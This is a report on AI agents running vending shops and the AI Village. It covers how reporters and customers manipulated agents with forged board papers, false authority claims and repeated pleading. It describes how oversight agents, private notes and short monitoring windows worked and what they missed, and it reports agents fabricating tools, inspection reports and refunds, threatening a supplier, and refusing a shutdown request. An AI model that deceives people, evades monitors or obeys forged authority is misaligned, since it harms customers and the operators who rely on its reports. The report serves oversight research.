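For an ordinary business, it seems better to tell the agent that a person reads its emails and can refuse to send them. If the agent has no other way to send email, the reviewer can block a message whether or not the agent has been told about the review. An agent that has been told might try harder to persuade the reviewer, which is another reason for reviewers to check its claims against other sources. Secrecy is easier to justify in an experiment testing how an agent behaves without apparent oversight.

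### When would approval end?

After the MacBook incident, Andon Labs said it is difficult to find every security flaw before deployment. It therefore planned to keep a person involved in high-stakes tool calls (an agent's requests to do something consequential, such as place a large order) until it was sure that both the models and its own control systems could resist this kind of manipulation.

The condition covers both things that went wrong with the MacBooks. The control systems hid the difference between two users, and the model accepted an absurd price. But Andon Labs did not say how it would become certain. It could, for example, have required that hundreds of customers try to trick the agents over several months and all fail. Without a test like that, outsiders can't tell whether the company has met its condition.

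Backlund had described a looser plan on the podcast. Once the models were a bit better, Andon Labs would probably set a spending limit, let the agents buy things and "see what happens". The founders also doubted that companies would keep people involved for long. Backlund expected agents to become at least a thousand times faster than humans, so companies would have little incentive to wait for approval. Petersson thought people would very quickly become extreme bottlenecks. Andon Labs wants to build controls for that future, so removing approval was partly the purpose of the experiment.

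About three months after the safety report, the second version of the Wall Street Journal's agent began placing orders of up to $80 without approval. This did not clearly break the company's commitment, since an $80 order is arguably not high-stakes. But the reporters soon persuaded that version to give everything away too, so the models were not yet robust against such tricks. By mid-2026, Andon Labs let Bengt, an agent in its own office, send emails and spend money without limits, and relied on watching it closely.

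## Why did the shops give goods away, and which remedies worked?

Even when people approved every purchase, the agents decided what customers paid. They gave away discounts, snacks and tungsten cubes, usually because a customer asked or made a false claim. Anthropic blames the models' training to be helpful. The most useful remedy in phase two of Project Vend was probably making Claudius research an item's cost before quoting a price. An AI manager reduced discounts, but refunds tripled. Despite these changes, reporters at the Wall Street Journal forged a board decision in late 2025 and got everything for free.

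### Discounts and tungsten cubes

In phase one, Claudius gave numerous discount codes to people who pressed for them on Slack. It also let many other customers use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted, according to Anthropic. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a novelty tungsten cube.

In an Anthropic video transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, an employee describes claiming to be Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and persuading Claudius to create a code that gave their followers 10% off. Someone mentioned the code after buying something expensive, and Claudius gave the employee a free tungsten cube. The 10% discount can't have cost much by itself, but other people learned from the free cube that it was worth asking. They claimed to be influencers too, or found other ways to get coupons. The employee thinks the shop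 went into the red after this.

A member of Anthropic's red team got $200 out of Claudius by falsely claiming that it had already promised a discount, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*.

Claudius sold other metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Customers didn't have to plead or lie to get these prices.

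Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers by one employee's estimate. The discount was therefore close to a general price cut. An item that cost the shop $8 and normally sold for $10 would sell for $7.50, a 50-cent loss instead of a $2 profit. When the employee questioned the policy, Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion it announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

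### Was training to be helpful the cause?

After phase one, Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests immediately. After phase two, the company suspected that this training had caused many of the agents' problems, and compared their decisions to those of a friend who just wants to be nice. An assistant normally tries to satisfy the person it is talking to. In a shop, that person is the customer, who wants a low price. The owner, who wants a profit, usually isn't in the conversation.

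Andon Labs' founders noticed the same habit in Claudius's stocking decisions. It tended to order whatever a single customer requested. Petersson told Latent Space that they had wanted it to behave like an entrepreneur, who might stock an unusual item if five other people also asked for it.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes all the agents on its office machines as very sycophantic, or too eager to please. A common mistake was giving discounts despite explicit instructions not to. The machines ran on six models, including some from OpenAI, so the problem was not limited to Claude. This fits Anthropic's explanation, since OpenAI also trains its models to be helpful assistants.

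Another influence on the agent that ran the $1 Happy Hour was a customer's request to put scores for trust and business in every message. The agent gave Ben ten out of ten for both while agreeing to the disastrous credit deal. Andon Labs thought it gave far more weight to these scores than to profits. In effect, the request had given the agent a new measure of success that favored generous deals.

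In phase one, Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and would not explain how to make harmful substances. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but asking for a cheap tungsten cube isn't dangerous, so that training would not have helped.

Some of Claudius's mistakes are harder to explain this way. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online in the US, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85, so eagerness to please doesn't explain this mistake. Claudius also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free.

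Poor memory may explain why the discount codes came back. Claudius could not keep the shop's full history in context and relied on notes, and Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges in phase one. If the decision to end discounts was not in the notes, or Claudius did not reread them, it would not have known about the decision when the next customer asked for a discount. It would also have had trouble checking a customer's claim that it had promised them something the week before.

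Anthropic's explanation has not been tested directly, because nobody has run the shop with a version of the model that lacked assistant training. The explanation probably accounts for the discounts and gifts better than for the missed sales. Better tools can supply missing prices and records, but they don't make an agent more willing to refuse requests.

### Costs, payments and procedures

In phase two, Claudius could always see what the shop had paid for each item in its inventory, which made accidental sales below cost less likely. This helped less with special orders, because the shop had not yet bought the item and had no cost on record. The craze for metal cubes had started with a special order.

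Anthropic also gave Claudius a customer database for tracking orders and deliveries. A written record of past promises could have exposed the false claim that cost the shop $200, if Claudius had checked it before paying.

Payment links, which let Claudius collect the money before ordering, did nothing to raise prices that were too low.

Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among its most effective changes. In phase one, Claudius often answered a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, its prompt required it to check both with its research tools before replying. The prices and waiting times it quoted went up but became more realistic. Anthropic describes this as rediscovering that bureaucracy matters, because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes. That is especially useful for an agent with a poor memory.

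The order of the steps probably matters too. When Claudius quoted a price before doing its research, the customer could treat the quote as a promise and bargain down from there. Doing the research first meant Claudius had the supplier's price before it made any offer, so it could calculate how much each discount would cost.

Anthropic says it was "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but these were still only instructions in the prompt. A customer who convinced Claudius that an order was exceptional might also convince it to skip the research. The checkout software could have enforced a stricter rule by rejecting any price below the recorded cost unless a person approved it. Anthropic mentions no such limit. Such a limit would have blocked most of the $1 Happy Hour sales of stocked goods whatever the agent believed, although a shop sometimes has good reason to sell below cost, such as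 when food is about to expire.

Anthropic says stronger prompts also helped, by getting around Claudius's tendency to give unwise discounts. But Andon Labs' agents gave discounts against explicit instructions. The two accounts may describe different prompts, or the same machines at different times.

Andon Labs had more success with reminders during the work. When its staff or a well-meaning customer reminded an agent that it was supposed to make a profit, and asked whether its plan was feasible, the agent often went back to trying to make one. A single question had this effect during the Happy Hour. A reminder may work better than the original prompt because it comes after the customers' pleas, when the agent is deciding how to answer them. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and by then the agent may have promised customers a lot. Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had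 made a meaningful profit by August 2025, even though its staff regularly intervened.

### Seymour Cash

Anthropic's best-known remedy was the "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash. Petersson said that Claudius wasn't prioritising the shop's finances, so they prompted a second agent very strongly to care about profit. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, presented this to CBS News as the answer to the employees' scams, saying that Seymour and Claudius would negotiate a price between themselves to offer the customer.

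Seymour also had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back on them. In one message, Seymour told Claudius that the CEO had to approve all financial decisions and that every price needed a margin of at least 50%. Seymour also set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, of which the shop had earned $2,649.20, and calculated the remainder as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

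The rule about margins was only a chat message, and the shop did not always keep to it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* cites Anthropic's chart as showing that hats with the shop's own name sold at a 50% loss. Anthropic says it isn't entirely sure why they were so cheap.

After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also reduced any savings.

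These figures don't show whether Seymour saved money, because Anthropic did not publish the sums involved. For example, a shop that gives 100 discounts worth $2 each and 10 refunds worth $20 each spends $400 on them. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the shop gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which cost $640. With larger discounts and smaller refunds, the same changes would save money.

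The targets may have encouraged the switch from discounts to refunds. A full-price sale meets a target of making no sales at a loss, even if the shop later refunds the customer. Refunds may also have risen because the shop was selling more. Anthropic reports the change in the number of refunds but not in the share of sales refunded. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

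Anthropic thinks Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same model. Neither objected to the illegal onion contract, for example. A second opinion is most valuable when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad deals and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%, but if the same deals fool both of them, the full 10% still gets through. Claudius and Seymour had different prompts but the same training, so an appeal that persuaded one was likely to persuade the other.

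According to Backlund, Seymour started out tough and kept track of the margins. Claudius would then explain that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. Their views gradually converged as they talked.

Petersson suspects that the agents were still helpful assistants underneath, however firmly they were prompted to be capitalists. After a few hours of conversation, most of the text in their context was their own, and outside facts such as sales figures made up a shrinking share. This could also explain the overnight conversations in which they drifted away from business altogether. Anthropic eventually reduced that problem with more aggressive prompting.

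A supervisor running on another company's model might make different mistakes, but it may also be too eager to please, as Andon Labs found its agents were on all six models it used. An ordinary program would be a more independent check on simple rules such as a minimum price, because nobody can persuade it to make an exception.

The merchandise agent, Clothius, was a more successful addition. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of work, in which Clothius designed and ordered custom products while Claudius focused on food and drink. Clothius did not have to overrule a colleague who was likely to persuade it.

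### What turned the losses into profits?

The shop lost heavily in April and May 2025 and then made consistent weekly profits from October, according to The Decoder's reading of Anthropic's chart. By then Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed the model, the prompts, the tools and the number of machines, and had added two more agents. They did not introduce these changes one at a time in matched shops, so Anthropic's ranking of the remedies is an informed judgement.

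Some of the profit came from changes to the products, which did not make the agents any better at refusing discounts. Custom merchandise such as stress balls had margins above 40%. Some tungsten cubes also became profitable, which was much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave logos on them itself.

Anthropic says it also helped that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. If customers ask half as often, the number of discounts halves even if the agent agrees just as readily. Readers could have separated this effect from any improvement in the agent if Anthropic had published the share of requests that Claudius granted before and after each change.

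Newer models seem to have helped. In 2026, Backlund said that Claudius had become better at not setting prices too low, so it needed a strict manager less. Seymour had moved on to new projects, such as selling a mystery box, while Claudius handled the daily requests.

In simulations, some newer models have made the opposite mistake. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year of Vending-Bench with a record average balance of $11,182 but ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that three earlier Claude models had lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8 did not. Refusing all refunds avoids Claudius's losses by passing them on to customers with genuine complaints, so a low number of refunds is a poor measure of success unless someone also checks which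 customers were owed one.

### The Wall Street Journal trial

Wall Street Journal reporters tested the set-ups from both phases, starting with the $1,000 balance and later adding the $80 order limit. Their tests could show whether the phase-two remedies worked against new, determined customers.

The agent was firm at first, telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Wilkins recounts in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the agent gradually gave in after the newspaper opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists.

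Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with the agent. Long persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots", according to PYMNTS, which draws on the newspaper's report. The agent then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", with everything in the machine free from noon to two o'clock on a Monday. It called the event an experiment in supply and demand without prices.

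The giveaway was supposed to last two hours. Another member of staff then convinced the agent that charging for goods at any time broke the newspaper's rules, and prices dropped to zero again. Other journalists persuaded it to sell more than just snacks. It also ordered the PlayStation it had earlier refused to buy, citing "marketing purposes", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*.

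The reporters succeeded in large part because they kept trying. A customer can try again after each refusal without losing anything, and the agent only has to give in once for the shop to lose money. If each message had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 140 messages would succeed is about 76%. Messages in a real conversation build on each other, so later ones may well be more effective.

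Long conversations can also weaken an agent's instructions. The Decoder mentions, as one possible explanation, that long chat histories overloaded the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The original rules would then be a tiny part of what the agent was reading. If so, starting a new conversation for each request might help more than a stern prompt at the start of a very long one.

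The second version of the agent had a manager, Seymour Cash, which at first corrected the shopkeeper's generosity. Seymour ended the free promotion and said it would wait for sales to come in.

Long then returned with forged documents stating that a supposed board had suspended Seymour's power to make decisions and had temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Seymour let Claudius make everything free again. Wilkins reports that Seymour resisted for a while first, but The Decoder says that both agents accepted the forgery without question.

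The trial ended after three weeks, with losses of about $1,000 or more. Graham called the result "enormous progress" and expected a model like Claudius to one day make its owner a lot of money. The agent had become quite capable at buying, having found, ordered and received some unusual goods, but the reporters could still decide what it bought and what it charged.

### Claims of authority

Long first succeeded by persuading the agent to be generous. The forged board documents instead changed the agents' beliefs about who was in charge. Even a perfectly stingy agent would give away its stock if it obeyed its board and believed the board had ordered it to. Knowing the cost of each item wouldn't help either, since a company's owners are entitled to run a promotion at a loss.

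Seymour, the manager, was especially vulnerable to this kind of attack because its authority over Claudius depended on both agents accepting it. The forgery turned Seymour off and then removed the prices. A minimum price in the checkout software would have survived because the reporters did not have the access needed to change the software.

Anthropic's staff had exposed this weakness before Seymour started work, when Claudius held a vote on what to call the new CEO. One employee proposed Jimmy Apples and convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had said every Apple employee supported the name. Petersson told Latent Space that the proposal received 164,000 votes and that Claudius called this revolutionary for democracy.

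Another employee, Mihir, suggested the name "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control and give the job to Seymour. In Petersson's version, the human CEO resigned the following day.

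Claudius mistakenly accepted one person's word for the votes of thousands, and it let customers choose the CEO when nobody had asked them to. A poll that allowed one vote per Slack account would have prevented the first mistake. To prevent the second, Anthropic would have needed to keep the choice of CEO outside the agent's control, so that Claudius could not change the CEO by announcing a new one.

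Andon Labs reports that one of the agents on its machines created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman, with no forgery involved. The company does not describe any orders from the chairman, so the appointment may have done no harm. But if the chairman had asked for free goods, the request would have come from someone the agent recognised as its superior. Checking the customer's identity would not have helped, because the customer really was the chairman.

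The customers who impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get $5 MacBooks exploited the same weakness, and the human approval step prevented the loss. A better safeguard would be to send the operator's instructions through a channel that customers cannot write to, and to tell the agent that no message or document from outside that channel can change its rules. The software would also have to enforce the most important rules, in case a customer persuades the agent to make an exception.

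Anthropic says that in phase two it did not add sophisticated guardrails or classifiers, which are programs that detect suspicious messages, to protect Claudius from manipulation. In Anthropic's video, a project member admits that the team misjudged how bad the agents were at noticing when something was weird. The speaker thought an agent would stay in its role more reliably if it could recognise when something fell outside its normal work. An unexpected board decision to abolish prices, for example, would be a good moment to stop and ask the operator.

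### The Fortune test

A newer agent, Vendo, did better in 2026. Its task was to buy essential items for people attending a conference in Arizona. Before the conference, Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune editors and reporters make requests to it. The journalists immediately tried to break it, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Vendo refused to buy edible insects, firearms or marijuana. One editor then used Claude to write a fake letter on the hotel's letterhead. The letter named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected it.

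This was a better result than at the Wall Street Journal, where forged papers fooled two agents, but the tests were not equivalent. Lichtenberg does not say what the letter asked for, but Petersson was relieved that it wasn't so easy to get illegal goods from an AI, which suggests that the editor wanted something illegal or at least restricted. Claudius had also refused sensitive items in 2025. Vendo may have spotted the forgery, or it may have refused the goods regardless of who had signed the letter.

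Vendo's refusal of edible insects is more informative, since insects are neither dangerous nor illegal. It suggests that Vendo kept to its task of buying essentials, whereas the newspaper's agent bought a live fish. However, Vendo did not face weeks of pressure from 70 journalists, and Lichtenberg does not report anyone sending it 140 messages about a single request.

Vendo resisted a forged letter but struggled with ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

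A Fortune employee also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and it refused. If only Andon Labs had the right to stop it, refusing a customer was correct. But an agent that rejects every unusual order will also reject genuine ones from its operator. A fairer test would use two letters asking for the same harmless item, one forged and one really from the hotel, and give the agent a way to check with the hotel. An agent that can recognise authority would fill only the genuine order.

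## How were the agents monitored, and what did monitoring miss?

Spending caps and approval steps each cover one kind of action, so the operators read what their agents wrote to catch everything else. Andon Labs combined human readers with AI monitors, while AI Digest let anyone on the internet watch. The operators learned a lot this way, but usually after an agent had acted, and often because somebody happened to ask a question. When Claudius began claiming to be human in spring 2025, several people noticed, but nobody managed to end the episode.

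### How Andon Labs read its agents' output

In August 2025, Andon Labs' staff could still read almost every conversation between the vending agents and their customers, because these took place on Slack. They could spot an absurd discount or a false promise there. But the agents also produced reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other, and Andon Labs found that its staff could not keep up with all of it.

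The company therefore ran oversight agents alongside the vending agents. The oversight agents read a short window of messages at a time and reported clear misbehaviour or obviously harmful content as it happened. Short windows kept costs down because an oversight agent did not have to reread a vending agent's whole history. The windows overlapped so that a question and its answer would not be separated.

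Andon Labs has not published its window sizes, but suppose each window held 50 messages and shared 10 with the next. Any two messages up to 10 places apart would appear together in at least one window. Messages 50 or more places apart never would, so an oversight agent could not compare a promise with an excuse given 50 messages later.

To find problems that developed slowly, the company periodically exported enough history to fill the context window of a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The model could connect events days apart, but by the time it reviewed them, customers had read the messages and perhaps acted on them.

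Andon Labs also tried to get the agents to reveal their goals by sending each one a scheduled message every day, asking it to reflect on what it was trying to do and what it had done. An agent that had drifted away from running a shop might say so, but it could also misremember its day or deliberately leave things out.

The agents could also write "private" notes. Andon Labs told them nobody else could see these notes, but staff and the oversight agents read them. The notes could show what an agent wrote when it thought nobody else would read it, but only while it believed what Andon Labs had told it. Andon Labs described the deception in a public report, so later models could learn about it from their training data or a web search.

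Some reasoning models did all their thinking internally and produced only tool calls. Andon Labs told them to also write a summary of their reasoning. It acknowledged that a more capable model could leave its real motives out of the summary if it realised that people read it.

By 2026 the company's agents ran around the clock. When Latent Space asked the founders how they got through all the logs, Backlund said they skimmed them, occasionally had a model read them, and were "probably missing some things". Keeping the agents' conversations on Slack helped, partly because the conversations were fun to read.

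### The cart, the pricing team and the inspection

Andon Labs says that nearly all the deception it found involved inventing something to please a customer. The most persistent case began when Backlund asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. The agent falsely claimed to have an internal script that logged in with the company's saved credentials, filled a cart and stopped at the final page for a person to click.

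The agent claimed to Backlund that the script did not appear in the list of tools because it ran on a separate server. When Backlund asked for the script's name and inputs, the agent supplied a name, "amz_cart_stager", and five inputs. It also described the output, including a checkout link that expired after 15 minutes. Backlund then threatened to replace its model or shut it down. The agent offered to stop filling carts "to avoid confusion" and asked for someone to buy a $299 Apple Watch, but it never admitted that the tool was imaginary.

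The made-up story probably cost nothing, because a person still had to place the order. Backlund could tell it was false because Andon Labs had built the agent's real tools. A customer would not have known what those tools were, and the technical details would have made the story more convincing.

A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, invented the pricing team. Petersson complained of being the only customer from outside the host company and asked who made sure that prices were fair to everyone. The agent described a team of four, including a compliance officer, and said that at least two of them reviewed every price change. Petersson asked for their names. The agent noted in its reasoning that it must not fabricate real names, but then made up four and sent them.

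Petersson also asked an agent running on the same model for the latest monthly safety inspection document, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged that it had no file, could not send email and could not guarantee that a link would be real. It still sent a made-up Google Drive link and a summary of the inspection, in which it reported that the wiring and fire suppression were in order. It also claimed to have emailed the full document, and offered an "integrity statement".

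Nobody stopped the agent from sending the names or the inspection report. Petersson was probably testing the agent and did not rely on its answers, but a building manager who believed the inspection report might have put off a real inspection. In all three cases one of the founders was asking the questions, and Andon Labs does not say that its oversight agents found any of the fabrications.

Other agents behave similarly in controlled tests. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes tests of 11 agents on tasks with broken tools, missing tools or unavailable files. All of them showed this kind of deception. They often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source without saying so, then confidently reported success. Several created a fake file, much as the vending agent had invented an inspection report. This suggests that the cause is not specific to vending machines,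 and that agents are most likely to invent something when they can't do what they were asked.

### Why a short window hides false statements

Suppose a customer asks about an order and the agent replies that it shipped this morning. To an oversight agent reading those two messages, the exchange looks normal whether or not the order exists. To check, the oversight agent would have to find the agent's order to the supplier, which might be hundreds of messages earlier. If the agent never placed one, the oversight agent would have to search the whole history to be sure. Andon Labs calls this lack of context the obvious limitation of its system.

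Even an agent's whole history may not show what happened if the agent wrote most of it. *Agents of Chaos* reports on two weeks in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that could run commands on a computer. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A monitor that reads only messages would miss this, so it needs the same independent records that a person approving an order needs.

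A monitor can benefit more from the right information than from a longer window. A list of the agent's real tools would have immediately exposed the Amazon cart. The agent's reasoning was enough to expose the fake inspection, because the agent wrote there that it had no file.

In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a refund for a faulty product and never paid it. A monitor reading only its emails would have seen good service, but in its reasoning the model had considered skipping the refund because "every dollar matters". Petersson said that lies of this kind show up mostly in the reasoning, whereas illegal price agreements between the simulated shops were visible in the emails. When a developer hides a model's reasoning, a monitor can still find the price agreements but will have trouble detecting the lies.

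Reading an agent's reasoning does not help when the agent has made a mistake, because the reasoning contains no sign of dishonesty. Andon Labs thinks most of its agents' false statements were unintentional and happened because the correct information had dropped out of the context window or the agent had not looked it up.

### The overnight conversations

In phase two of Project Vend, staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and its manager, Seymour Cash, had been talking all night. In the exchange that Anthropic published, Seymour wrote "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" in a message celebrating 12 hours and 47 minutes of progress from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and counted 27 notes recording it.

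The messages were on Slack, so people detected them easily, but only after the agents had spent the night writing them. The known harm was the cost of running the models and a night without useful work. Similar exchanges could do more damage in a business that needed to answer an urgent message at 3 a.m.

An oversight agent might have let the conversation pass even if it had read every word. Andon Labs told its oversight agents to look for misalignment and harmful content, and two agents congratulating each other are not obviously harmful. If an oversight agent had reported the conversation in the middle of the night, someone would also have had to be awake to act on it. A simpler safeguard might have worked better, such as software that pauses two agents after they exchange 50 messages without a customer's message or a sale.

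The operators had some warning. Anthropic had already described a "spiritual bliss attractor state" in its published safety assessment of Claude 4, the model family both agents belonged to. When two copies of the model were left to talk to each other, they tended to drift towards spiritual themes and emojis.

Andon Labs later measured the pattern by converting the agents' messages into lists of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings had similar numbers and could be grouped together. A language model then labeled each group, using terms such as "religious" and "existential" for one of them. This kind of analysis can find problems that nobody thought to search for, but only after the conversations have ended.

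### 31 March and 1 April 2025

On the afternoon of 31 March, during phase one, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, where no one of that name worked. When an employee there pointed this out, according to Anthropic, Claudius became irked and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During the night it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*. It then began to act as if it were human.

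The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius responded to the confusion about its identity by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius then realized it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic security told it that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees and went back to running the shop.

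People at Andon Labs, and then at Anthropic, noticed the problem almost immediately. Claudius responded to the first correction with a threat and to the second with a burst of emails to security. Anthropic does not know how Claudius recovered, but as far as its account shows, no safeguard ended the episode, and Claudius ended it itself by inventing an excuse.

The operators could presumably have switched the agent off, but Anthropic does not explain why they let it continue. They may have wanted to see what would happen. Backlund also told Latent Space that code reused from the simulation made the agent annoyingly hard to restart, although neither company connects this with the episode.

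The dummy email tool limited the effects without anyone having to notice the problem, since Claudius could not flood the security team's inbox or hire another restocking company. Its promises to deliver in person did reach customers, but Anthropic reports no harm from them.

The invented meeting also shows the risk of using an agent's notes for monitoring. Someone who read only the notes would have found a plausible explanation attributed to an official source, and would have had to ask the security team to disprove it.

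### Watching the AI Village

AI Digest let the public monitor its agents. Visitors to the AI Village website can watch the agents work, replay earlier sessions, and read each agent's memory and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), as Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. The agents ran for only two hours each weekday at first, and later for about four. These limited hours made them easier to supervise than agents running a shop around the clock, and prevented them from talking to each other overnight while people slept.

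In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a 2025 interview, AI Digest's founder Adam Binksmith said that a team member was "often" watching the agents. A language model also summarized each day, with instructions to look for errors, and often found mistakes that the agents had missed. To investigate further, the team could load most of the village's history into a model with a very large context window and ask it questions. They also relied on viewers to point things out in the chat and on the project's Discord server.

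AI Digest withheld the agents' Google passwords from them because the agents would have leaked them on the public live stream. An agent that got logged out had to ask the staff for help by email or in the chat. The chat did not show who was staff, so the agents had to remember which names belonged to people who could fix things.

Viewers could not stop an agent, but until mid-2025 they could talk to it. During the first fundraiser they persuaded agents to make a video game, watch cat videos and tutor someone in maths in Spanish, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. AI Digest had to introduce chat moderation earlier than planned. Other viewers were useful. One pointed out that an agent was trying to email donors at an address it had made up, so debugging would not help.

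Some of the help from viewers did not make the agents safer. Some viewers coached them through CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Another viewer suggested that people might be ignoring the agents' emails because the agents signed them with the names of AI models, so the agents chose pseudonyms. OpenAI's o3 became "Olivia Zhao". Claude Opus 4 began keeping a list in its memory of which visitors were helpful and which not to trust.

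Even when people pointed out an error, the agents did not always correct it. While they were planning a public event in San Francisco, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then created an empty file with a matching name, which gave the other agents something to look for. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, all four agents searched for the list for four days, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

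How the agents stored memories helps explain this. They regularly compressed their notes to save space, and Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* points out that after enough summaries only the conclusion survives. An agent can then no longer tell that a "fact" started as a guess. o3 was especially prone to this. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how it made up realistic placeholder data when it got stuck and later forgot that the data was fake. AI Digest removed o3 from the village after o3 had spread false information for months.

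AI Digest hasn't published how quickly its staff respond to problems, but two cases give some idea. Staff ended a fruitless search for an event venue by day 20 and told the agents to pick a park. In 2026, according to AI Digest's model-written summary, agents believed for weeks that the previous year's fundraiser had raised $232, and celebrated beating that total, before Binksmith told them it had actually raised $1,984.

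By then the public could no longer correct such mistakes in the chat. AI Digest had closed it to humans midway through a merchandise-selling contest in 2025, and it was still open only to agents, according to *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026). Closing the chat ended most of the distractions but also removed viewers' quickest way to report an error. One persistent supporter still reached the agents elsewhere online and told them that their links were broken and their thank-you letter generator was misleading. The agents fixed both.

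At least once, AI Digest staff stepped in to stop the agents from unintentionally misleading people, in this case about payment and ethics board approval for an experiment with human participants. In other cases, staff found out too late. Agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing false claims, and the only checkmates in a chess tournament had come from agents using a chess program instead of choosing their own moves.

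The public record is most useful for reconstructing events after they happen. When an unwanted thank-you email from the village caused an outcry at Christmas 2025, the software developer Simon Willison used the replay to investigate. His investigation helped hold AI Digest to account, but only after the email had arrived.

### How much did the monitors miss?

In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that AI Digest had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without noticing a "smoking gun", meaning an agent stating that it intended to lie and then lying. The team later had 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning checked for intentional deception and found 64 cases in which an agent planned to fabricate something and then did. Some of these may have happened after November, but staff and viewers had probably missed others.

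The 64 cases amount to about one in 1,700 summaries, but this is not the rate at which the agents said false things, because the search looked for stated intentions. Tekofsky had found none behind the false claims in the emails. The review may also have missed an unknown number of stated intentions.

Agents sometimes caught each other. After viewers voted on whether o3 should remain the village's leader, o3 announced that it had won without looking at the results. Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked and found that nine of the 13 votes were against it. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which agents tried to sabotage the village without getting caught. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, each on its second attempt. That so few succeeded was encouraging, but the agents knew the game was about sabotage, so they had more reason than usual to be suspicious.

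AI monitors also raise false alarms. *The best lack all conviction*, an account of a confusing day in the village, describes a Claude Opus agent that checked whether it had replied to a comment on its blog. The website showed an empty reply box instead of the existing comment. The agent concluded that this was a "confirmed hallucination", but it had misread the page.

Petersson described a similar problem with reviews of Vending-Bench runs. When Andon Labs asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whether anything interesting had happened in a run, it sometimes called the run super interesting when it wasn't. The same kind of review later found Opus 4.6's lies and price agreements, so it was worth doing despite the false alarms.

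Neither Andon Labs nor AI Digest seems to have published how often its monitors catch a real problem or raise a false alarm. Both rates matter because serious problems are rare. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 windows, of which 10 contain a real problem. If it catches 90% of the problems and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless windows, it will raise 9 genuine alarms and about 200 false ones. A reviewer then has to check about 23 alarms for each real problem found, and may stop reading them carefully.

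Operators could measure both rates by planting false statements in old logs and counting how many their monitors find. Andon Labs could run its oversight agents on the conversations about the Amazon cart and the fake inspection, with and without the list of real tools, to see whether they notice anything before Backlund or Petersson does.

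## What happened when AI Village agents asked strangers for money and attention?

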